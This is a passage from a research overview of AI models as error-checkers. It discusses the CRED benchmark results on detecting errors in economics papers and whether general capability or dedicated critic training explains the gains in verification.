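*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) offers broader evidence that general models have improved. It tested 80 configurations on CRED, a benchmark that measures how often models detect errors in economic studies of public policies, such as taxes and subsidies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, detected around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models detected five in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%.

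The 99% recall applies to papers with one error each, and recall fell when a paper had more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, on Codex 5.5 at its high setting, so their precision figure doesn't show how many false alarms came with the 99%. The benchmark also covers only the types of error in its codebook, so it is weaker evidence about other types.

### Does special training still matter?

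These results have two possible explanations. The first is that general ability now substitutes for critic training. A model that knows more mathematics or economics can recognise more false claims, and one that reasons at length can check them. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained on HalluPeer, raised 3 false alarms on the real peer reviews, while the best fine-tuned model raised 252.

The second explanation is that the general models had already received some critic training. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex to review code, and Codex models also produced the best recall on CRED and most of Sun's results. DeepSeek trained a later model partly with the data and rewards from its proof verifier. This doesn't prove that the newest Codex models had similar training, or that practice at reviewing code helps a model check an economics paper. But "prompted only" describes just what the researchers did,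 and the developer may already have trained the model to find errors.

If general ability is enough for a model to find errors, developers can skip critic training and still expect their next model to find more of them. But if the ability comes from critic training, a model trained without it could get better at writing convincing answers and no better at finding their flaws.

Results from small models provide some evidence for the second view. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only to solve problems, it solved more of them but didn't become a better verifier. In two other studies, one by Yang, Zhu and colleagues and one by Lin and colleagues, models with 4 to 32 billion parameters improved on natural errors after critic training. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their largest model became a better judge of final answers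 just by learning to solve problems.

Neither CRED nor Sun's study can separate the explanations for the largest models, because neither compares copies of one model with and without critic training. A developer could run that experiment by leaving all examples of judging and reviewing out of one copy's training, then testing both copies on convincing errors by unfamiliar authors, mixed with many more sound answers.

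Small trained critics are also cheap to run, but this advantage is shrinking. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the lowest price for reaching 50% recall on CRED fell about 90-fold in a year, and that combinations of mostly open-weight models were very cost-effective. They also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely leave unread.
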